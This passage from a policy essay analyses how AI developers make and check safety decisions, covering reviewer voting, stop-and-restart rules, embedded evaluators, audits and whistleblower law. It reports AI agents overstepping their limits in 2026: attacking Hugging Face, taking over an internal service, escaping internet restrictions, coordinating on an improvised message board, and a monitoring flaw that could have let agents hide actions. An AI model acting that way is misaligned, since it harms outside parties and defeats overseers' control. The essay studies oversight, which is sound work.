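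Partial overlap also makes the veto rule much less effective. If the reviewers voted alike half the time and independently the other half, the rule would let through 10.4% of unsafe models, the same share as a majority vote of independent reviewers.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board's Safety and Security Committee all depend largely on tests and reports by the same staff, so their three reviews are probably worth less than they appear. Another committee reading the same report would add little. OpenAI would probably gain more by giving one existing reviewer the raw transcripts, or a few engineers to run different tests.

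### The unilateralist's curse

Shared evidence has the opposite effect when one approval is enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers several people who want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgement, the most optimistic one acts, so the group acts more often than it should.

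This applies to AI developers, since any one of them can publish a model's weights without the others' consent. Suppose five companies have built similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe and publishing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. With ten companies, it is 89%. If the companies shared their test results and always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 20%.

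Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their reasoning and give some weight to the group's view before acting. This advice is reasonable for scientists who share a goal. Competing companies probably also need a binding rule, because a company that publishes may gain customers. One drawback of deferring to the group is that the one company that disagrees may be right.

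The curse works in reverse when any one person can block something. OpenAI lets each senior leader who reviews a training run's safety documents veto the run. If five leaders reviewed each run with the error rates in the example, 41% of safe runs would fail their first review. That may be acceptable if the leaders can lift a mistaken veto in a day or two, but much less so if the veto lasts for months.

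### OpenAI's summer of 2026

The arithmetic does not account for time. Several groups of staff saw part of the problem in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the work continued or soon resumed. This timing comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No decision to stop is publicly known |
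| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
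| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | The investigation had identified one research model as the main cause | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

The attack began two weeks after the 27 June advice and four days after testing resumed. It isn't clear who could have stopped the evaluation in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff determined that it could continue, but OpenAI wrote only that they "advised" this, so somebody else may have made the final decision. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart either. It now plans to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear at the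 time.

The on-call staff may have had a sensible reason for their advice, since a test of hacking ability will produce suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But stopping one evaluation for a few days would have done little harm, so even a small chance of a serious escape would have justified it. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

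The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and an internal team had seen the message board six weeks earlier. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the people in charge of the response had incomplete information. The outside review does not settle whether the June advice was reasonable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

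OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning might have given the staff better evidence, but it was not running on these tests. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

In September, a research model got around the internet restrictions in its training environment, and staff were slow to act despite better monitoring. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking alarms applied to this alert, they took about five times as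 long as allowed.

Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI can now halt research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which leaves the decision as the main delay.

### Making decisions without consensus

A group can decide quickly by letting one person decide when it can't agree. Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management researcher, found something similar in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), a study of eight microcomputer companies. The faster management teams made major decisions within about four months, while the slower ones took six months or more. The fast teams still followed current figures on the business closely and compared several options at once.

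The faster teams first tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the area decided after hearing everyone, a method Eisenhardt called "consensus with qualification". The slower teams tended to keep waiting for agreement or for a deadline that forced a choice. The companies that decided quickly in this way performed better.

The study supports naming a person who can settle a safety dispute, but it is much weaker evidence about who that person should be. In the companies Eisenhardt studied, the executive who made the final choice usually ran the area concerned, which in the Tuesday dispute would be the head of the product team. She also studied only eight companies in one industry and measured success by how well they did as businesses. A company that released dangerous products quickly might have scored very well on that measure for years. The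 decisions she counted as fast took weeks or months, so the study offers little guidance to an engineer with 30 minutes to judge an alarm.

### Fair procedure and commitment

A designated authority can order a test, but the product team usually has to help run it. If the team thinks the test is pointless, it may assign its least experienced engineers or choose the easiest attacks. The head of safety would then learn very little from her two weeks.

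How she makes the decision may affect this. Audrey Korsgaard, David Schweiger and Harry Sapienza tested the idea on existing management teams in *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (1995). During a decision-making exercise, the researchers varied how team leaders treated members' suggestions. When leaders showed that they had considered the suggestions, members thought the process was fairer and were more committed to the decision, more attached to the team and more trusting of the leader.

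Following this might take the head of safety an afternoon. Before deciding, she could ask the product team to explain why its filter was adequate, repeat the argument back to them, and tell them which part had not persuaded her. A fuller explanation might also have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023, though perhaps not enough to prevent the staff revolt.

But the managers in the experiment didn't stand to lose a product launch or $20 million in sales. The researchers measured attitudes after an exercise, not how hard people would work on a test they had opposed for weeks. A leader can also learn to look attentive without ever changing her mind, and staff would probably notice after a few disputes. The study gives good reason to hear objections properly, but it is weak evidence that doing so will win over people with a lot to lose.

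### Outside approval in software teams

Many software companies require a manager or a committee outside the team to approve each change before it goes live. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim examined this practice in *Accelerate* (2018), using several years of surveys about how teams build and operate software. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams that had colleagues review one another's changes, or had no approval process at all, performed better.

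Outside approvers often see only a short description of the change, which may be why they catch so few faults. Slow approval can also encourage teams to combine changes into large releases, which are harder to check than small ones.

These findings are correlations based on people's reports about their own teams. A company may impose outside approval on a team because the team's software keeps failing, in which case the approval may be preventing even more failures. The surveys cover ordinary faults, such as an outage that engineers can fix by restoring the previous version. If outside approval prevented one disaster in ten thousand releases, it would barely affect a team's failure rate, but it might still be worth the delay.

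The surveys are therefore most useful for the small, frequent changes that AI developers make between releases. If engineers adjust a filter several times a day, automated tests and a colleague's review will probably do more good than a weekly committee. The evidence is much less relevant to the first release of a far more capable model, or to publishing its weights, because engineers can't restore the previous version once others have copied the weights.

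### What imposed safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", but the estimate does not cover the rest of the company's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing the monitored models account for. If it were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total. OpenAI also said that the cost varied substantially between jobs, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass it on to customers.

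The losses from delays are harder to estimate. The pause that OpenAI announced in August stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and a second pause, in September, lasted 11 days. The restrictions on Astra also interrupted some safety research, though OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems first. Anthropic's delay in November was to last at least six weeks, but a company would lose much less from a six-week delay if its competitors stopped too.

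Some of these safeguards may be disproportionately expensive for small companies. The computing cost of monitoring scales with use, so it takes a similar share of a large or small developer's budget, but staffing has a fixed minimum. Keeping one person on call at all times takes 168 hours a week, or at least five employees on 40-hour weeks, however few models the company has.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, made a similar argument after OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. He said that teams, technology, policies and review committees "slow down development", but added that the safeguards might be necessary even if they also protected established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

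The pauses had benefits too. During the one in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training. If it had kept training, another model might have found them first.

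### Stopping alone and restarting together

A company can use different rules for stopping work and restarting it. It can let one person stop a training run, as Toyota lets one worker signal for the line to stop, and require several people to agree before the run continues. OpenAI has parts of this arrangement. A researcher or a monitoring system can stop a research job, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, and any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

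This rule would have addressed both weak decisions before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, anyone who was worried could have stopped the evaluation without persuading the on-call staff. On 7 July, the people who wanted to resume testing would have needed agreement from others, ideally including someone from the team that had seen the message board in May, who might have explained why the messages mattered. The rule would still have failed in June if nobody was worried enough to use it.

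After a stop, the product team also has to show that the work is safe enough to continue. That rule would have put Thiokol's engineers in a much stronger position.

Requiring agreement to restart does not by itself ensure a careful check. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A stricter rule would require someone outside the research team to test the fixes before work resumed.

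Requiring wider agreement would be excessive for minor alarms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company added tests and monitoring before it restored limited access. The new monitor can pause a session, but the employee using the model can then decide alone that the alarm was false and continue. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision with the person who wants the work finished, so it makes sense only when a mistake would do little harm.

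False alarms waste more time when restarting is slow. Suppose any of 20 people can stop a project, and each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake on any working day. The chance of at least one mistaken stop is then 18% a day. If the team can restart within half an hour, it loses about 1% of its working time. If gathering the signatures to restart takes two days, the project is idle for roughly a quarter of the time.

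People can also abuse the rule. An employee who opposes a project could stop it again after every restart, effectively banning it without approval. A rival team might stop a run to free up computers for its own work. If restarting requires unanimity, one member of the group could refuse until the others agreed to something unrelated.

Managers can abuse it too. They might describe a restarted run as a new one to avoid the review, or fill the restart group with people who depend on the head of product for promotion. They could also punish the first person who stops a run by mistake, and few others would then risk stopping one. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often staff use its system or how many stops followed false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use it too freely or hardly at all.

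A few additions would limit these problems. A stop could expire after two days unless a second person, from outside both teams, confirmed it. Restarting could require a majority, with at least one vote from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. The company could require anyone who stopped the same run twice to give a new reason the second time. It could also promise not to punish honest mistakes, though staff would probably believe this only after someone had made an expensive mistake and kept their job.

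The rule also depends on stopping being safe. Engineers can usually restart a training run from a saved copy and lose little work. But switching off a model that a hospital relies on to flag urgent scans could delay treatment, and security teams may need a model to find flaws before attackers do. One person should be able to stop systems like these only if staff have a backup ready.

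## Holding the authority to account

A head of safety could fail in three ways in the Tuesday dispute. She could approve the model because she is tired of arguing. She could demand two weeks of tests for every release, even harmless ones. Or she could serve the wrong interests, for example by approving the model because her own shares will rise when it ships. A dangerous release may eventually hurt someone and prompt an investigation, but a needless delay or a bad motive might never come to light.

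### A record of each decision

The cheapest check is a written record, which she would complete before anyone knew how the decision turned out.

| Entry | In the Tuesday dispute | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model wrote attack code in a few trials | Silence, if nothing follows |
| Requirement | Two more weeks of tests | Excessive demands, if every model gets the same one |
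| Objection | A filter already blocks most such requests | Whether she answered the product team's best argument |
| Interests | Shares, bonuses and reporting lines of the person deciding | A conflict of interest |
| Decision and reasons | Who decided, when and why | Who is responsible |
| Waiver | What the company skipped, and until when | Exceptions that have become permanent |
| Result | What the tests found | Whether the delay was useful |

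The record should include decisions to do nothing. A one-line entry would have settled who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

When disasters are rare, a reviewer judging whether she stops too much will learn more from her reasons than from her results. Suppose she orders 40 two-week delays and the tests never find anything serious. The product team could say she wasted $800 million, but in the invented dispute, a delay is worthwhile for the public if it has a 0.4% chance of preventing the damage. If all 40 delays had exactly that chance, there would still be an 85% probability that none of them prevented anything. A reviewer could use the log to refute a bolder claim, such as that one delay in ten prevents a disaster, because the chance of 40 delays preventing nothing would then be only about 1.5%.

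Developers publish much less than this. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning on major releases and Anthropic promises to report departures from its safeguards, but neither promise would produce a list of the times management rejected a safety recommendation. When the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) testified in a lawsuit, the public learned that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when the committee has used its powers, how staff reported incidents to it, and how it responded. Federal agencies, by contrast, must publish summaries of their AI waivers.

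When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Outsiders also have no list of incidents to check that number against. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

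Publishing the full log would help attackers by revealing weak safeguards, and staff might stop recording their objections if they expected them to become public. A company could instead give the complete log to its board and publish only the number of objections, waivers and overrides, adding details once it had fixed the weakness. But the board would still be relying on the company's staff to keep an honest log.

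### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some of its staff and systems. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal agents, or whether anyone responds to the monitors' alarms.

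METR ran the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That is a good result for three weeks' work by one person, but it provides little evidence about the systems that person did not examine.

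The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was harder. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI, and they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

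In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's March pilot shows that the company will admit an outside evaluator, METR, and let it report its findings, but not how much a permanent evaluator would see or what would happen if one criticised a decision by Amodei.

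Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond. Serious problems that the developer did not fix would go to a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to the government. This matters because evaluators have no veto. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

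### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
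| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo will test claims specific enough for evidence to disprove, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Apollo can read relevant code, training data and records, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

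The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may meet, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly essential to the pilot.

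Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control of its report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings, which could be one of the most valuable parts of the agreement because the committee has no known staff of its own.

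Critics say that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would give OpenAI less control over what the assessors examine.

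OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has a fair argument for starting small, since six strangers with unlimited access could leak valuable secrets or become a target for spies. It also signed these agreements voluntarily. But the critics are right that this is much less than Altman promised, and the limits on conversations with staff are the hardest to justify on security grounds. Evaluators should meet employees who think managers ignored a warning, and those employees may not want OpenAI to know about the meeting.

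The four pilots are also better suited to finding dangerous models than bad decisions. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might find that a monitor flagged an agent and nobody responded, but its role does not include asking why an executive approved a release. No one is looking for unnecessary delays either.

### Audits required by law

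Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues explain. The auditor could catch a developer that promised a test and then skipped it but, like California's attorney general, could do little about a vague promise.

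The developer also hires its own auditor, and an auditor who finds too many faults may not get next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

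The factory experiment provides much stronger evidence than most research on AI oversight, because chance decided which factories got the new system. The system would be harder to copy for frontier models. An inspector can measure smoke again the next day, while two competent auditors might disagree about whether a company's safety tests were adequate. Few organisations can do the work, too, so a random draw might keep selecting the same ones. Paying auditors from a common fund would still be easy.

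Two Californian bills have proposed state oversight of AI auditors. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but the certifiers would compete for customers, so a developer could choose the least demanding one and then use its certificate in court.

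### Protection for staff who report a danger

Employees can often see failures that no evaluator knows to look for. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents at frontier developers. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report every month. They must give their officers and directors a summary at least once a quarter, so a report can't easily stop with the manager it concerns.

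The protection doesn't cover every engineer who might notice a problem, although California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a breach of the law. It also doesn't cover reports to newspapers or outside evaluators. It mainly guards against dangers being kept quiet, but an engineer who thought the head of safety was blocking harmless models would usually have nothing illegal or dangerous to report.

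The EU has extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and employers normally have three months to tell a whistleblower what they have done about a report. It can also protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Member states apply the directive through their national laws, so it might not protect an engineer in San Francisco.

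### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the weeks after Altman's promise about embedded evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the investigators' technical point of contact.

OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It alleged that the researchers had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers disputed this and said the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees.

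Either side could be right. A company has to be able to dismiss anyone who gives away secrets, including a safety researcher. But if the three shared only what the investigators needed, OpenAI punished them for making the investigation work. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what they shared, and OpenAI has most of that evidence.

The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. Another employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a missed alarm now has to guess what is allowed, and risks losing a very well-paid job by guessing wrong. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would help. All three researchers have since criticised the November agreements, and Korbak called Altman's original promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

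Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 31 October 2026). Their party was in the minority, so they could not compel him. Democrats will control both houses and have the power to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the records behind the dismissals, though it would probably choose which companies to investigate partly for political reasons.

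### Directors' duty of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to oversee the company. The *Caremark* decision of 1996 established that directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. Later decisions added that they can be liable if they consciously ignore warnings from such a system.

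Shareholders rarely win these cases, but some of the exceptions have involved safety. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, the most important risk in its business. In 2021, a lower Delaware court let a similar claim over the 737 MAX proceed because Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. Insurers for Boeing's directors paid $237.5 million to settle.

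A board that never asked whether its AI agents could escape might face a similar claim. Since a 2023 decision about McDonald's, senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, which could extend to a head of safety who ignored obvious warnings. But the duty requires only an honest effort at oversight, so directors who read the report on the attack code, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably not be liable, even if the decision was bad.

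The people hurt by a model can't bring these cases. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money normally goes to the company. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh its public purpose. Courts are even less likely to punish a board for delaying too much, since they usually defer to directors' business judgement.

### Dismissal and court review

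Whoever can dismiss the head of safety can use that power to correct any of her failures, but also to remove her for doing her job. OpenAI's leadership appoints its safety advisers, and Anthropic's policy does not specify who can remove its Responsible Scaling Officer. If the head of safety had a fixed term and could be dismissed only for reasons that the board approves and publishes, a company could still remove her for blocking everything, but it would be more embarrassing to remove her for an objection that was justified.

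A duty to give reasons needs a remedy for breaching it. American presidents must give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025, Trump removed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

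A regulator's order can end up in court, where it is easier to defend if the judge defers to officials. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave the Pentagon considerable deference when it upheld the exclusion of Anthropic. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated would have had a judge decide afresh whether to stop a training run, without deferring to the government. The commerce secretary would have had to approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

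Wiblin thinks this would make the brake very hard to use. He doubts, for example, that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly count as "present or impending" under the draft. He is campaigning for tougher treatment of AI companies, but his objection is sound, because the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous when the main dispute is often about how dangerous it is. Thiokol's engineers lost the same kind of argument in 1986. However, a judge who deferred completely would do little to protect a company from an official who wanted to punish it. A reasonable compromise would let a short order take effect on modest evidence and require more evidence for each extension.

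Courts are far less useful when a regulator does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer could therefore challenge an order to stop much more easily than people worried about a model could challenge an agency that let it continue. Company law has the opposite bias, because it occasionally punishes directors for ignoring a danger but almost never for being too careful.

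### The imbalance of blame

The drug regulator is the standard example of an authority with reason to be too cautious. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and Congress may hold hearings. If it delays a drug that would have saved as many people, those people mostly die of the disease they already had, and nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency, complained in 1974 that congressional committees had often held hearings to criticise approvals, but he couldn't find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

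The agency's most famous success supports the same conclusion. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962, and Congress passed a law that year requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. His estimate is disputable because the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less steeply.

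More recent work suggests that the mistake varies by disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one, and concluded that the usual statistical standard was too strict for the deadliest diseases without good treatments and too lenient for some milder ones. A regulator that applied one standard to every AI model would probably also be too strict with some and too lenient with others.

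Blame can also push the FDA to move faster. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. The victims of delay had become visible because they were alive, organised and knew what they were waiting for. Congress later set deadlines for drug reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the result.

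An executive under commercial pressure may face the opposite imbalance. Suppose the tests in the Tuesday dispute have a 1% chance of preventing the damage. On average, they would save the public $50 million and cost the company $20 million. But 99 times out of 100 the tests would prevent nothing, and an executive who skipped them would look right for saving the company $20 million. The executive may also receive a bonus for the release, whereas an FDA reviewer gets no share of a drug's profits.

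Some evidence suggests that managers respond to this kind of pressure. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 American financial executives. Roughly 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. The survey didn't cover safety tests, but their cost is just as immediate and their benefit just as uncertain.

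A visible disaster can change both sides' incentives. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's executives had good reason to fear another one, and they withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials may attract more blame for stopping an AI model than for delaying a drug, because people notice immediately when a product they use disappears. When the US government had Anthropic take down Fable 5, customers and security specialists complained within days.

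An agency's excessive caution and an executive's excessive optimism would not cancel each other out. The agency's caution will usually prevail when a release needs approval from both, but the executive's optimism will prevail when the model stays inside the company and no agency has a say.
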